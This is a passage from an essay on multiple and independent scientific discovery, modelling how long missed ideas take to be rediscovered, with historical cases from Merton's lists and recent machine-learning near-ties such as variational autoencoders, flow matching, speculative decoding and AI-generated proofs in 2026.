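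"Missed" in this model means that nobody made the discovery while the opportunity lasted. The average number of successes, μ, is the discovery rate multiplied by the length of that period, so at Clancy's 2–3% a year it takes 33 to 50 years for μ to reach 1. At that value, about 42% of the discoveries that anyone makes in Price's model are multiples, compared with 2.9% of proteins in the records. The long period helps to explain this gap, because a third of Merton's multiples spanned a decade or more, whereas competing protein models had to arrive within months of each other to count.

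In 1983, the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a rival model in which each discovery makes another one less likely, because the news reaches people still working on the problem. They thought this model fitted the historical lists better than pure chance and gave the spirit of the age a larger role. It also changes the estimate of missed discoveries. If each feasible discovery would have been made twice on average without any news, people miss only 14% of them, and the record contains fewer duplicates than that average implies because many rivals stopped work.

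Price and Simonton's model also assumes that every discovery is equally easy, but Merton's figures suggest that difficulty varies. The table compares his figures with the Poisson model and with a model in which μ follows an exponential distribution across discoveries, with many hard ones and a few easy ones. Both models match his doublets and triplets exactly.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Equal chances | Varying chances |
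|---|---|---|---|
| none | unknown | 490 | 2,205 |
| one | not counted | 419 | 628 |
| two | 179 | 179 | 179 |
| three | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| four or more | 34 | 13 | 20 |

Letting the chances of discovery vary brings the model closer to the actual number of discoveries with four or more discoverers, though it still predicts too few. It also raises the estimated share of missed discoveries from 43% to 72%. Simonton's conclusion that many discoveries fail is believable, but no one can calculate the share from doublets and triplets, because models that predict similar numbers of those can predict very different numbers of discoveries that nobody made.

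Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that discoveries with many discoverers are more common than the Poisson distribution allows in four sets of data: Merton's list, a list of 1,434 multiples by Simonton, 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 that they identified themselves from citations. For their own set, they looked for papers that had displaced an older paper. They scored each paper with a disruption index:

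D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. A paper with a high D has largely replaced the work it built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers with D above 0.2 and at least 100 citations, and treated those with the same most-cited reference as discoveries of the same thing.

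That test is too loose to establish that two papers made the same discovery. One of Li and colleagues' examples is sound: in 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both built on Kurt Gödel's work and reached equivalent results by different methods. They also credit the structure of DNA independently to Watson and Crick and to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray data before they built their model. Li and colleagues also report that 62% of highly disruptive papers are in the same field as the paper they displaced, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. This is weak evidence that the papers made the same discovery, since scientists mostly cite their own field anyway.

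The excess of discoveries with many discoverers also appears in the older lists, so it does not depend on that method. It shows that some breakthroughs were very likely, though Li and colleagues think it supports Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable. The excess probably arises because some ideas are much more likely to be found than others. If so, the data are also consistent with there being many ideas that hardly anyone was going to find.

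### Rates that differ, change or disappear from view

Using the average discovery rate for every idea also makes the estimated wait too short when rates differ. Suppose nine ideas in ten have a discovery rate of 1% a year and the tenth has a rate of 20%. The slow ideas take 100 years on average and the fast one takes five, so the mean wait is about 90 years, and the chance of a gap of at least 20 years is 74%. Applying the average rate of 2.9% to every idea would give a mean wait of 34 years and a 56% chance of such a gap.

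The error is larger for ideas that no one has found yet. After 20 years in this example, someone has almost certainly found the fast idea, and nearly all the remaining ideas have a rate of 1%. Researchers measure duplicates among completed discoveries, which overrepresent easy ideas. A forecaster who applies the measured rate to an idea that a field has failed to find for decades will usually be too optimistic.

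Rates also change as a field learns more. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) describes several discoveries that became much easier once someone had supplied an "unlocking idea". In 1859 Bernhard Riemann outlined how to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out among large numbers. Two people independently completed the steps 37 years later, in 1896. Around 2003, three proofs of one result in algebra appeared, all of which relied on a 70-page classification from 1987. These cases show that several people can make a discovery in the same year after decades in which nobody did, but they don't show how often this happens, because Whitty picked them for being coincidences.

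The time it takes to rediscover the same idea can vary widely. In 1619 Johannes Kepler classified the ways to cover a flat surface with regular polygons so that every corner looks the same. According to Whitty, an obscure French author named Paul Robin rediscovered this classification in 1887, followed by a Scottish mathematician in 1905 and an Italian entomologist in 1907. The first rediscovery took 268 years, and the next two came within 20 years after that. An average rate over the three centuries would have been badly wrong for nearly all of that time.

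To allow for a changing discovery rate, a forecaster replaces λw in the formula with the sum of the rates for each year. If the rate starts at 2% and doubles every ten years, the chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years is 42%, compared with 67% at a constant rate. If the rate halves every ten years, the chance is 81%. Clancy considers both directions possible, because new knowledge may make a missed discovery easier, or researchers may stop looking at the subject.

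Rates can fall in mathematics when progress requires expertise that few people have. Whitty's example is a 1977 conjecture about colouring networks. Tom Fowler proved it in his 1998 doctoral thesis, using a large body of theory that only a small, closely connected group had mastered. Two separate groups had made the conjecture at the same time, but Whitty thinks the chance of a second proof in 1998 was remote.

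Researchers can rarely check any of this directly. Once a result is published, the people best able to rediscover it are likely to read about it and work on something else, so no one learns how long rediscovery would have taken. The best exceptions are unpublished discoveries. The English scientist Henry Cavendish left many in his notebooks, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes how Merton used them as evidence that other people would make the same discoveries. Other people did, but after very different waits. In the early 1770s, Cavendish measured how the force between electric charges weakens with distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

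### Communities cut off from each other

War and political rivalry can hide published work from a whole community for years. Two communities separated this way should keep making the same discoveries if most ideas have many potential discoverers, and increasingly different ones if most ideas have few.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists from opposing sides largely stopped meeting at conferences. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. They also translated paper titles into English and used software to measure how similar the papers' subjects were. Before the war, American papers resembled papers from the Central Powers about as closely as they resembled other American papers. The similarity then fell every year until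 the war ended, and it never fully recovered.

The two sides chose different topics when they could not read each other's work, but this is poor evidence about discovery rates. Two papers with similar titles may contain different discoveries, and governments on both sides had redirected many scientists to military problems. The war was also too short for a clear test. If the other side had a 2–3% chance of duplicating each discovery in a given year, it would duplicate only 8–11% of them in four years. Even a 10% yearly chance would lead to about a third being duplicated.

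The Cold War lasted much longer. Clancy draws on George Borjas and Kirk Doran, economists who studied what happened to American mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov had spent four decades building a school of mathematicians that included Vladimir Arnold. Americans worked on the school's subjects far less than the size of American mathematics would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

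Whitty gives examples in the other direction. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that a fast method for deciding whether a logical formula can ever be true would also solve a huge class of other problems quickly. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, discovered roughly the same thing in Moscow. Kolmogorov had measured the complexity of a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it, an idea Ray Solomonoff had already developed in the United States. In 1954 two Americans reported a theorem about the greatest flow a network can carry, and Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in his 1956 thesis in Bratislava.

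Borjas and Doran's examples are memorable because one side lacked a discovery, and Whitty's because both sides had it, so neither collection shows how often discoveries were duplicated. The citation evidence is also ambiguous. American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more after the barriers fell, which suggests that they learned things they had not known. But Clancy points out that the number of mathematics papers and the citations they received did not change much. Perhaps American mathematicians had already made the most important Soviet discoveries independently, or had heard about them during the Cold War.

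Clancy suggests a better test, which is to take the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that did not reach the West and count how many describe something Western mathematicians also found. After 20 years of complete isolation, a discovery rate of 2–3% a year implies 33 to 46 matches, and a rate of 10% implies 88. These numbers are far enough apart that even a rough count would be informative. It would be hard, though, to show that news of a paper had never crossed the border.

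### Whether multiples show that discoveries are inevitable

Merton thought that if one person in a multiple had failed, another would have succeeded, "as we know from the fact that he did." He still thought genius mattered, because he saw a genius as doing the work of many less talented scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. A genius may therefore account for much of the discovery rate λ for many ideas at once. Losing that person would delay many discoveries, but others would still eventually make them.

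The theory that discoveries become inevitable once enough knowledge has accumulated has to explain why rediscoveries are sometimes decades apart. *What's in a name?* objects that it does not account for someone who makes a discovery long before everyone else. Merton's answer to this problem, quoted in *Revolutions in Chemistry*, was that discoveries far apart on the calendar may be nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time" if the societies concerned had reached a similar state of knowledge. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute and much less useful for forecasting, since nobody can convert social and cultural time into calendar dates.

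Philosophers have mostly argued about a different kind of inevitability. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, traces the debate to Ian Hacking, who asked whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would contain or imply the same results. The physicist Sheldon Glashow thinks it would, even if the investigators were aliens. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, thinks physics could have been equally successful without quarks, because physicists adjust their theories and instruments to fit each other and could have done so in many ways.

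Multiples seem to favour Glashow, but *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), from the science newsletter *Measure for Measure*, gives the standard objection. Scientists who work separately on the same question have usually read the same literature and learned the same methods, so it is no surprise they reach the same result. They might all have reached a different one if their field had developed differently. On this argument, multiples are equally compatible with both positions.

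The objection is weaker when the discoverers had little in common. Whitty discusses the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in formulas for adding up powers of whole numbers. They appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Historians who looked for contact between the two traditions concluded that the discoveries were independent. But this is only one case, and it comes from mathematics, where correct answers can vary less than theories of particles can. The philosopher Léna Soler proposed the ideal test, in which two isolated communities of physicists start from the same point and ask their own questions. The war and the Soviet Union provide only imperfect versions of this test.

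Hacking's own position fits the history of bacterial sex well. He thinks the questions scientists ask depend on history, but that once they ask a question properly, the answer is more or less fixed.

Even a firm believer in inevitability accepts that history affects when discoveries are made. Martin gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists might have found earlier, and in the United States, if Congress had paid for a larger accelerator. So a forecaster could agree with Glashow and still expect to wait 50 years for an idea. Pickering's view may be more optimistic, because if several different ideas could do the same job, someone has to find only one of them, and their discovery rates add together. If three adequate ideas each have a 2% chance of being found each year, the mean wait for the first is 17 years, compared with 50 years for a single idea.

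### Ideas that look important in advance

Clancy's distinction between ideas that scientists can see will be important and all other ideas also applies to waiting times. If one person fails to find an idea that looks important, one of the many others looking for it is likely to find it fairly soon. But Clancy thinks it quite plausible that nobody would reproduce a typical paper or patent within 20 years if it were erased from history.

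Several kinds of evidence support the idea that more important discoveries attract more seekers. In Hill and Stein's main protein data, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for those that only one team solved. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to report being scooped, even after he accounted for how many papers they had written. More valuable patents are also more likely to block a later application, though some of those applicants may have been copying.

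None of this measures the discovery rate for a breakthrough. Clancy's figure of 10% a year is illustrative and assumes that important ideas are discovered at about four times the average rate. The true rate could be much higher for some important ideas. It could also be lower than the number of people searching suggests, because people who share a mistaken assumption, as Widrow's group did about sharp thresholds, do not search independently.

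Clancy thinks long waits are most likely for ideas whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight. Few people look for these ideas, so the wait can depend heavily on whether one scientist carries on. In 1970, someone looking at Linnainmaa's work on rounding errors would have had no reason to expect many rivals.

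## Simultaneous discoveries in recent machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually post a paper online as soon as they finish it, often months before a conference or journal accepts it. The posting dates show to the day how far apart two teams finished, which historians could seldom establish for Merton's cases. Since 2013, several pairs of teams have nearly tied, some on methods now in everyday use. What a near-tie implies about how long rediscovery takes depends on how much each team knew about the other.

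### Teams that did not know of each other

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. One, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the image from them. The numbers are partly random, so that after training the second network can turn fresh random numbers into new images. This randomness was an obstacle, because backpropagation cannot work out how a weight affects the result of a random draw. The solution, which researchers call the reparameterization trick, is to draw the random part separately:

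z = μ + σ × ε

Here z is one of the compressed numbers, μ and σ are outputs of the encoder, and ε is a random number from a fixed distribution. The network's weights don't affect ε, so the program can treat it as one more input and apply the chain rule to μ and σ as usual.

Two researchers in Amsterdam posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) on 20 December 2013. It introduced the variational autoencoder, which combines the reparameterization trick with an encoder network. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind, in London, posted the same combination 27 days later. Kingma and Welling noted in a revised version that the DeepMind team had worked independently, and their later review, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), credits both papers with the trick. Rezende's team relied on theorems that Robert Price published in 1958 and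 Georges Bonnet in 1964, so the two teams had simultaneously found a use for mathematics that was partly decades old.

In the autumn of 2022, three teams arrived at nearly the same method for generating images. It mixes each training image with random noise in a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure image to pure noise, always in the same direction (noise minus image). A network learns to predict that direction from the mixture alone. To make a new image, the program starts with fresh noise and follows the predicted directions backwards.

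Xingchao Liu and colleagues in Texas posted their version, rectified flow, on 7 September. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden in New York posted stochastic interpolants on 30 September, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues, mostly at Meta, posted flow matching on 6 October. *Text-to-Image Rectified Flow as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2024) calls them "multiple concurrent works". According to *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2023), flow matching and the first round of rectified flow are equivalent if the noise follows the standard bell curve.

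The teams added different things. Liu's team retrained the network on its own output to straighten the paths from noise to image, so that the program could follow them in fewer steps. *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023) describes a version of this retraining that, with a perfectly trained network, makes the paths straight without changing which image each sample of noise leads to.

All three teams built on recent work on diffusion models and submitted to the same conference, whose deadline was 28 September. A deadline can make work finished months apart look simultaneous, so the 29 days between the first and last posting are a poor measure of how far apart the teams had the idea.

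### Teams that started from the same earlier work

A language model normally runs once for every word it writes. Speculative decoding, which *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) defines as "Draft-then-Verify", makes this faster. A small model quickly drafts several words, and the large model then checks them all in a single run. *S⁴C* (2025) traces the approach to a 2018 paper by Mitchell Stern and colleagues. Their exact version required the large model to always choose its most likely next word, whereas chatbots usually choose at random among several likely ones.

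Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google posted a rule for random choice on 30 November 2022. Suppose the small model gives a word probability p and the large model gives it probability q. The program keeps a drafted word with probability

min(1, q/p)

If the small model drafts a word 60% of the time and the large model would choose it 30% of the time, the program keeps half of those drafts, which brings the word back to 30%. When it rejects a word, it draws a replacement from the words that the small model drafts less often than the large model would choose them. The program is therefore exactly as likely to produce any given text as the large model alone.

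Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind posted the same rule on 2 February 2023. They wrote that they had worked independently of the Google team and had the same core idea. Alphabet owned both organisations but did not merge them until that April.

If Leviathan's team had worked on something else, the field would have gotten the rule 64 days later. But both teams built on Stern's 2018 paper, and without it both might have been much slower. A duplicate discovery shows that the field didn't need one of the discoverers, but not whether it needed the earlier work they shared.

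A more recent cluster also has a common source. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model rates each word. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab drew attention to the method in October 2025. In January 2026, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) used the same model as both student and teacher, with only the teacher shown the correct solution. The student learns to write answers that the teacher rates as likely.

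*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) followed in February with nearly the same idea, except that the teacher receives a critique of the student's first attempt. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) groups the January paper with two others from the same year, by Shenfeld et al. and Hübotter et al., whose teachers receive demonstrations or feedback. Those two papers share authors, so they are not separate discoveries. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) also treats the versions with feedback as extensions of the 2025 method. It is too early to know whether any of this work will matter as much as the earlier cases.

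### Teams that knew a rival had succeeded

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known model that reasons at length before answering. The company said that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's results improved with more training and more reasoning time. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

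On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies released reasoning models with detailed technical reports. DeepSeek released R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5. Many outsiders had guessed that OpenAI's o1 needed a separate program to search through possible solutions or to grade each step. Both companies found that it was enough to let the model write at length and reward it mainly for correct final answers. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without first showing it examples of good answers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), R1-Zero learned to reflect on and check its work, although its text was hard to read and mixed languages. Moonshot put more emphasis on long reasoning and on problems with images than DeepSeek did.

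OpenAI had already shown both companies that reinforcement learning could produce such a model. Knowing this, a company could justify spending months on the method even after its first attempts failed. The two Chinese teams may have worked out their methods independently of each other, but their simultaneous results are weak evidence of how long the field would have taken to produce such a model without o1.

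DeepSeek may also have had more direct help, from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saw "substantial evidence" of this. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher Tunstall could not rule it out completely, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's outputs. Copying may therefore have saved DeepSeek time, but other laboratories could apparently have used its published method without OpenAI's data.

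A rumour can be enough to make a rival start work. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after its researchers heard that others had solved two of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. It used about 10,000 AI agents, spent millions of dollars and announced the proof a week later.

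Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician in New York, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same subject. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster reported that they had proved a similar breakdown for the related Euler equations. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem in a very different way, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed that method.

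Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's approach and adopted it. OpenAI denied using their work. It said it was unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Historians of earlier disputes looked for letters and conversations between rivals, but for this one they would also need to know what went into a model's training data, which even OpenAI could not say for certain.

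### Proofs hours apart

In July 2026, two teams posted proofs, three hours apart, that there is an efficient form of "unclonable encryption", which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from copying a secret message and reading both copies later. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Seyoon Ragavan of MIT sent his proof to a friend whose adviser, Prabhanjan Ananth, had just told him about another proof. Ananth had worked with Amit Sahai in Los Angeles.

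Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. He and Sahai then heard a speaker mention in a talk that it was still open, and both turned to the same new OpenAI model. Ragavan redirected the model every two hours, while Sahai's team used a system that makes models criticise their own solutions. Both papers credit the model with the core ideas. They worked separately, but both would probably have failed if the model had not been good enough.

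On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-generated proof of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979, and OpenAI released another AI-generated proof of it a few hours later. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n table by adding up certain products of its entries. Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

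According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's model proved that the number of steps grows at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, while OpenAI's proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n, since nᵏ equals exp(k × log n) and both exponents of log n are above 1. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, but OpenAI's weaker bound suggests that its model was not simply reworking what Anthropic had just released.

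| Discovery | First posting or release | Next | Gap | What the teams shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoders | 20 December 2013 | 16 January 2014 | 27 days | general literature |
| Flow matching and its relatives | 7 September 2022 | 30 September and 6 October 2022 | 23 and 29 days | work on diffusion, a conference deadline |
| Speculative decoding with random choice | 30 November 2022 | 2 February 2023 | 64 days | a 2018 paper, an owner |
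| Reasoning models after o1 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | same day | knowledge that o1 worked |
| Self-distillation | January 2026 | February 2026 | about a month | a 2025 method |
| Unclonable encryption | July 2026 | July 2026 | 3 hours | a talk, an AI model |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 | a few hours | a 1979 conjecture |

### From near-ties to a waiting time

Suppose that half of all such ideas have a duplicate within two months. The formula for the discovery rate then gives

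λ = −ln(1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.35 per month

The mean wait for rediscovery would be 1/0.35, or about three months, compared with the 33 to 50 years that Clancy's figures imply for an ordinary research project. If the wait were as short for the ideas AI still lacks, it would hardly matter to a forecaster whether any particular researcher gave up.

The cases in the table cannot establish that half of such ideas have duplicates, because the table, like Merton's list, leaves out the singletons. The implied wait is very sensitive to the true share:

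| Share with a duplicate within two months | Mean rediscovery wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months |
| 10% | 19 months |
| 5% | a little over 3 years |
| 1% | about 17 years |

The first five rows of the earlier table are near-ties in machine learning. They make up half of the field's ideas of similar importance since 2013 if there have been ten such ideas, and 1% if there have been 500. Both totals are defensible, because a count of ten might include only ideas that changed the whole field, while a count of 500 might include every method that became standard in some part of it.

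People also notice coincidences mainly when the discoveries are close together in time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's team posted its paper on diffusion models in March 2015, and Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method by a different route in July 2019. Few people would call these discoveries simultaneous, but forecasters need evidence of gaps like this one, which was more than four years. A two-month limit would exclude even speculative decoding, which misses it by three days.

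The rate of discovery may be high when two teams finish but have been low for years before. Four years, or 24 two-month periods, passed between Stern's paper and Leviathan's. If there had been a 50% chance of someone finding the rule in each period, the chance that nobody would find it in all 24 would have been about one in 17 million, so the rate must have been much lower at first. It probably rose as companies built models so large that running them became a major expense, which gave more people a reason to look for ways to speed them up.

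All of the machine learning cases extended lines of work that many people were pursuing. Researchers already wanted better image generators, faster language models and models that could reason, and they could tell quickly whether a new method worked, so a three-month wait is believable for ideas like these. The near-ties provide almost no evidence about an idea like bacterial sex, which hardly anyone was looking for.

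### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Measuring the gap between open-weight and closed models avoids part of this selection, because researchers can do it whether or not two companies finish close together. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and lets people use the model only through its own service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days by which each major open-weight model trailed the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a common index. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175. The average for these five is 107 days, or three and a half months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used its own index and found a similar average lag of four months for the period since January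 2026.

These averages may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so their models can seem to have caught up before they are equally capable.

The few months that open-weight models take to catch up do not measure how long independent rediscovery would take, because their developers can read papers, hire people from rival companies, train on rivals' outputs and see which abilities are possible. They can also raise scores by spending more on known methods. The AI newsletter Interconnects distinguishes between two of the Chinese models in this way, describing DeepSeek-R1 as an unusually quick move to a new kind of model and Kimi K3 as good execution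 in areas already well understood.

DeepSeek-R1 is therefore the best comparison for a missing idea. DeepSeek took 130 days to match the o1 preview, knowing that the idea worked and roughly what it was. Rediscovering the idea without that knowledge would presumably have taken longer, and some evidence supports this. In November 2023, journalists reported that OpenAI had a promising project on mathematical reasoning, which later reports identified as the forerunner of o1. Even with those rumours to go on, no rival released anything comparable in the ten months before o1's release.

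This comparison is also imperfect. Some of the 130 days went to training and testing a model rather than working out the idea, and computing power became cheaper between 2023 and 2025. A rival may also have had a similar method in 2024 and told nobody.

### What companies do not publish

Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. They may also have had the same ideas earlier without publishing them. If two companies make the same discovery and neither publishes it, the discovery is missing from the public record. If only one publishes, the record shows a singleton, although the discovery was a multiple. If a single company makes a discovery and keeps it secret, the rest of the field still lacks the idea.

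Secrecy can make multiples look either rarer or more common than they are. Suppose that companies make 100 discoveries, of which 40 are multiples, each made by two companies, and 60 are singletons, each made by one. Suppose also that each discoverer independently has a 50% chance of publishing. Both companies would publish 10 of the 40 multiples. Another 20 multiples would look like singletons because only one company published, and 30 real singletons would become public. Multiples would then appear to make up 17% of the 60 public discoveries, though they make up 40% of all discoveries.

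Now suppose that a company always publishes when its rival does, to share the credit. Of the 40 multiples, 30 become public, and all 30 appear as multiples alongside the 30 published singletons. Multiples then make up 50% of the record, which is too high.

The VP ≠ VNP proofs look more like the second case. OpenAI probably could not have found a proof, written it up and had a computer check it in the few hours after Anthropic's release, so it must have already done most of the work. If Anthropic had published a month later, OpenAI might have published a month later too, or much sooner if it had wanted to be first. The few hours between the releases reflect how fast OpenAI could respond, so they don't show how much time passed between the two discoveries.

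News of a discovery sometimes gets out before publication, often garbled. Just after those proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption used online. The company actually announced an attack on a little-used form of encryption. The attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. A rival acting on the rumour would have known that Anthropic had found something, but would have looked for the wrong thing.

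Dated internal records could show when each company first had an idea. Inventors used laboratory notebooks this way in patent interferences. AI companies keep equivalent evidence in the histories of their code and training runs, which outsiders cannot normally see.

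## Whether more researchers and money shorten the wait

AI research has grown so fast that discovery rates measured in other fields may not apply to it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* that five leading AI conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) report in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* that AI papers had 4.2 authors on average in 2021. If that average held in 2025, that year's conference papers list more than 80,000 authors, counting each person once per paper. Spending on AI hardware has grown even faster, by about 2.5-fold a year, and companies spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021.

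If n teams look for an idea independently, and each has a small chance p of finding it in a year, the discovery rate is

λ = n × p

Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the mean wait. Suppose the rate for some idea was 2% a year in 2017, which implies a mean wait of 50 years. If the number of teams looking for it grew as fast as the number of conference papers, the rate in 2025 would be about 16% and the mean wait about six years. But many of the new teams may be looking for something else or making the same mistake.

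### Duplicated effort as insurance

In 1963, American research funders worried about "wasteful duplication" and hoped a new information exchange for the biological sciences would help them avoid paying two teams for the same work. Merton thought this could backfire. He accepted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems, which a competent scientist will solve once he starts work. But on a hard problem most attempts may fail, so a funder who pays for only one could easily end up with no solution.

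Suppose each team has a 5% chance of solving a problem within five years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 40% with ten teams, 92% with fifty and 99% with a hundred. Merton wanted to find the point where extra teams stop adding much, which he called the optimum amount of redundancy. He admitted that he had "barely and far from rigorously formulated" this question, let alone answered it. He also admitted that nobody knew how many scientists, of what ability, a given problem needed.

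If a hundred teams each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, but if each has a 0.1% chance, it is only about 10%. Nobody can measure a team's chance of solving a problem that no one has ever solved. The teams may also fail for the same reason. If there is a 30% chance that they all share a mistaken assumption that prevents success, as Widrow's group and others did about on-off units, adding more teams cannot raise the chance of success above 70%.

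Merton also thought duplication helped discoveries get recognized. Scientists often overlook a published discovery, and each independent repetition gives them another chance to notice it. Neural network researchers overlooked Linnainmaa's and Werbos's versions of backpropagation before taking up Rumelhart's. Having more researchers in a field can therefore shorten the wait for a discovery to be recognized, as well as the wait for it to be made.

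### Cheaper experiments and faster news

Cheaper computing lets more people retry old ideas. If computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, an experiment that cost $1 million in 2016 costs about $17,000 in 2026. Many university groups can afford that, so researchers no longer need to convince a large company before an old method gets a proper test. The AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum hopes his own work will benefit from such a change. In a 2017 interview quoted in *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), he took encouragement from the history of backpropagation but thought that success for his ideas "might take another couple decades".

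Researchers also hear about successful ideas sooner, because their colleagues post preprints and share code. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year at the five conferences had language models among their keywords. There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban call such surges "phase transitions," in which a topic stays marginal for years, then grows rapidly at several conferences within one to three years.

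Barriers between parts of the field may also have fallen. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) examined 63,000 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. After the rise of large language models, established NLP authors increased the share of their papers at general machine learning conferences by 8.6 percentage points. Language and vision researchers who publish in the same places should be less likely to miss a useful method than Fukushima, who designed his network without backpropagation.

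*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the average time for the most-cited fifth of computer vision papers to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400. The drop probably exaggerates how much faster researchers notice good work. If a field publishes three times as many papers and 1% of them still cite a certain method, the method reaches 100 citations in a third of the time even if nobody hears of it any sooner.

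### What happens when everyone pursues the same approach

Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000, and 95% of them then pursue one approach. That leaves 500 people working on everything else, half as many as the whole field had before. Thousands of researchers may be looking for the missing idea if it belongs to the popular approach, but if it belongs to another, fewer may be looking for it than before the field grew.

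Whether it really has fewer depends on how the original 1,000 divided their efforts. If 600 of them already followed the popular approach, the number working on everything else has risen from 400 to 500. The number of people working on an approach changes by

growth of the field × (new share ÷ old share)

So in a field that grows tenfold, an approach loses people only if its share falls by more than a factor of ten.

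Klinger and colleagues summarise several economic explanations for why researchers might crowd into the same areas. In a model by Daron Acemoglu, a researcher who keeps an unfashionable technology alive bears the cost, but most of the benefit goes to others if the field later needs it. In Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani's model, competition draws too many people into areas where the rewards look high. Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus studied companies whose discoveries build on one another, and found that they would race for whatever pays soonest, even if another line of research were worth more in the long run.

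These models explain why crowding could happen, but they don't measure how much there is. They also show a weakness in the argument for duplicated effort. Having a hundred teams protects the field if one of them fails, but if they all use the same approach and it doesn't work, they will all fail.

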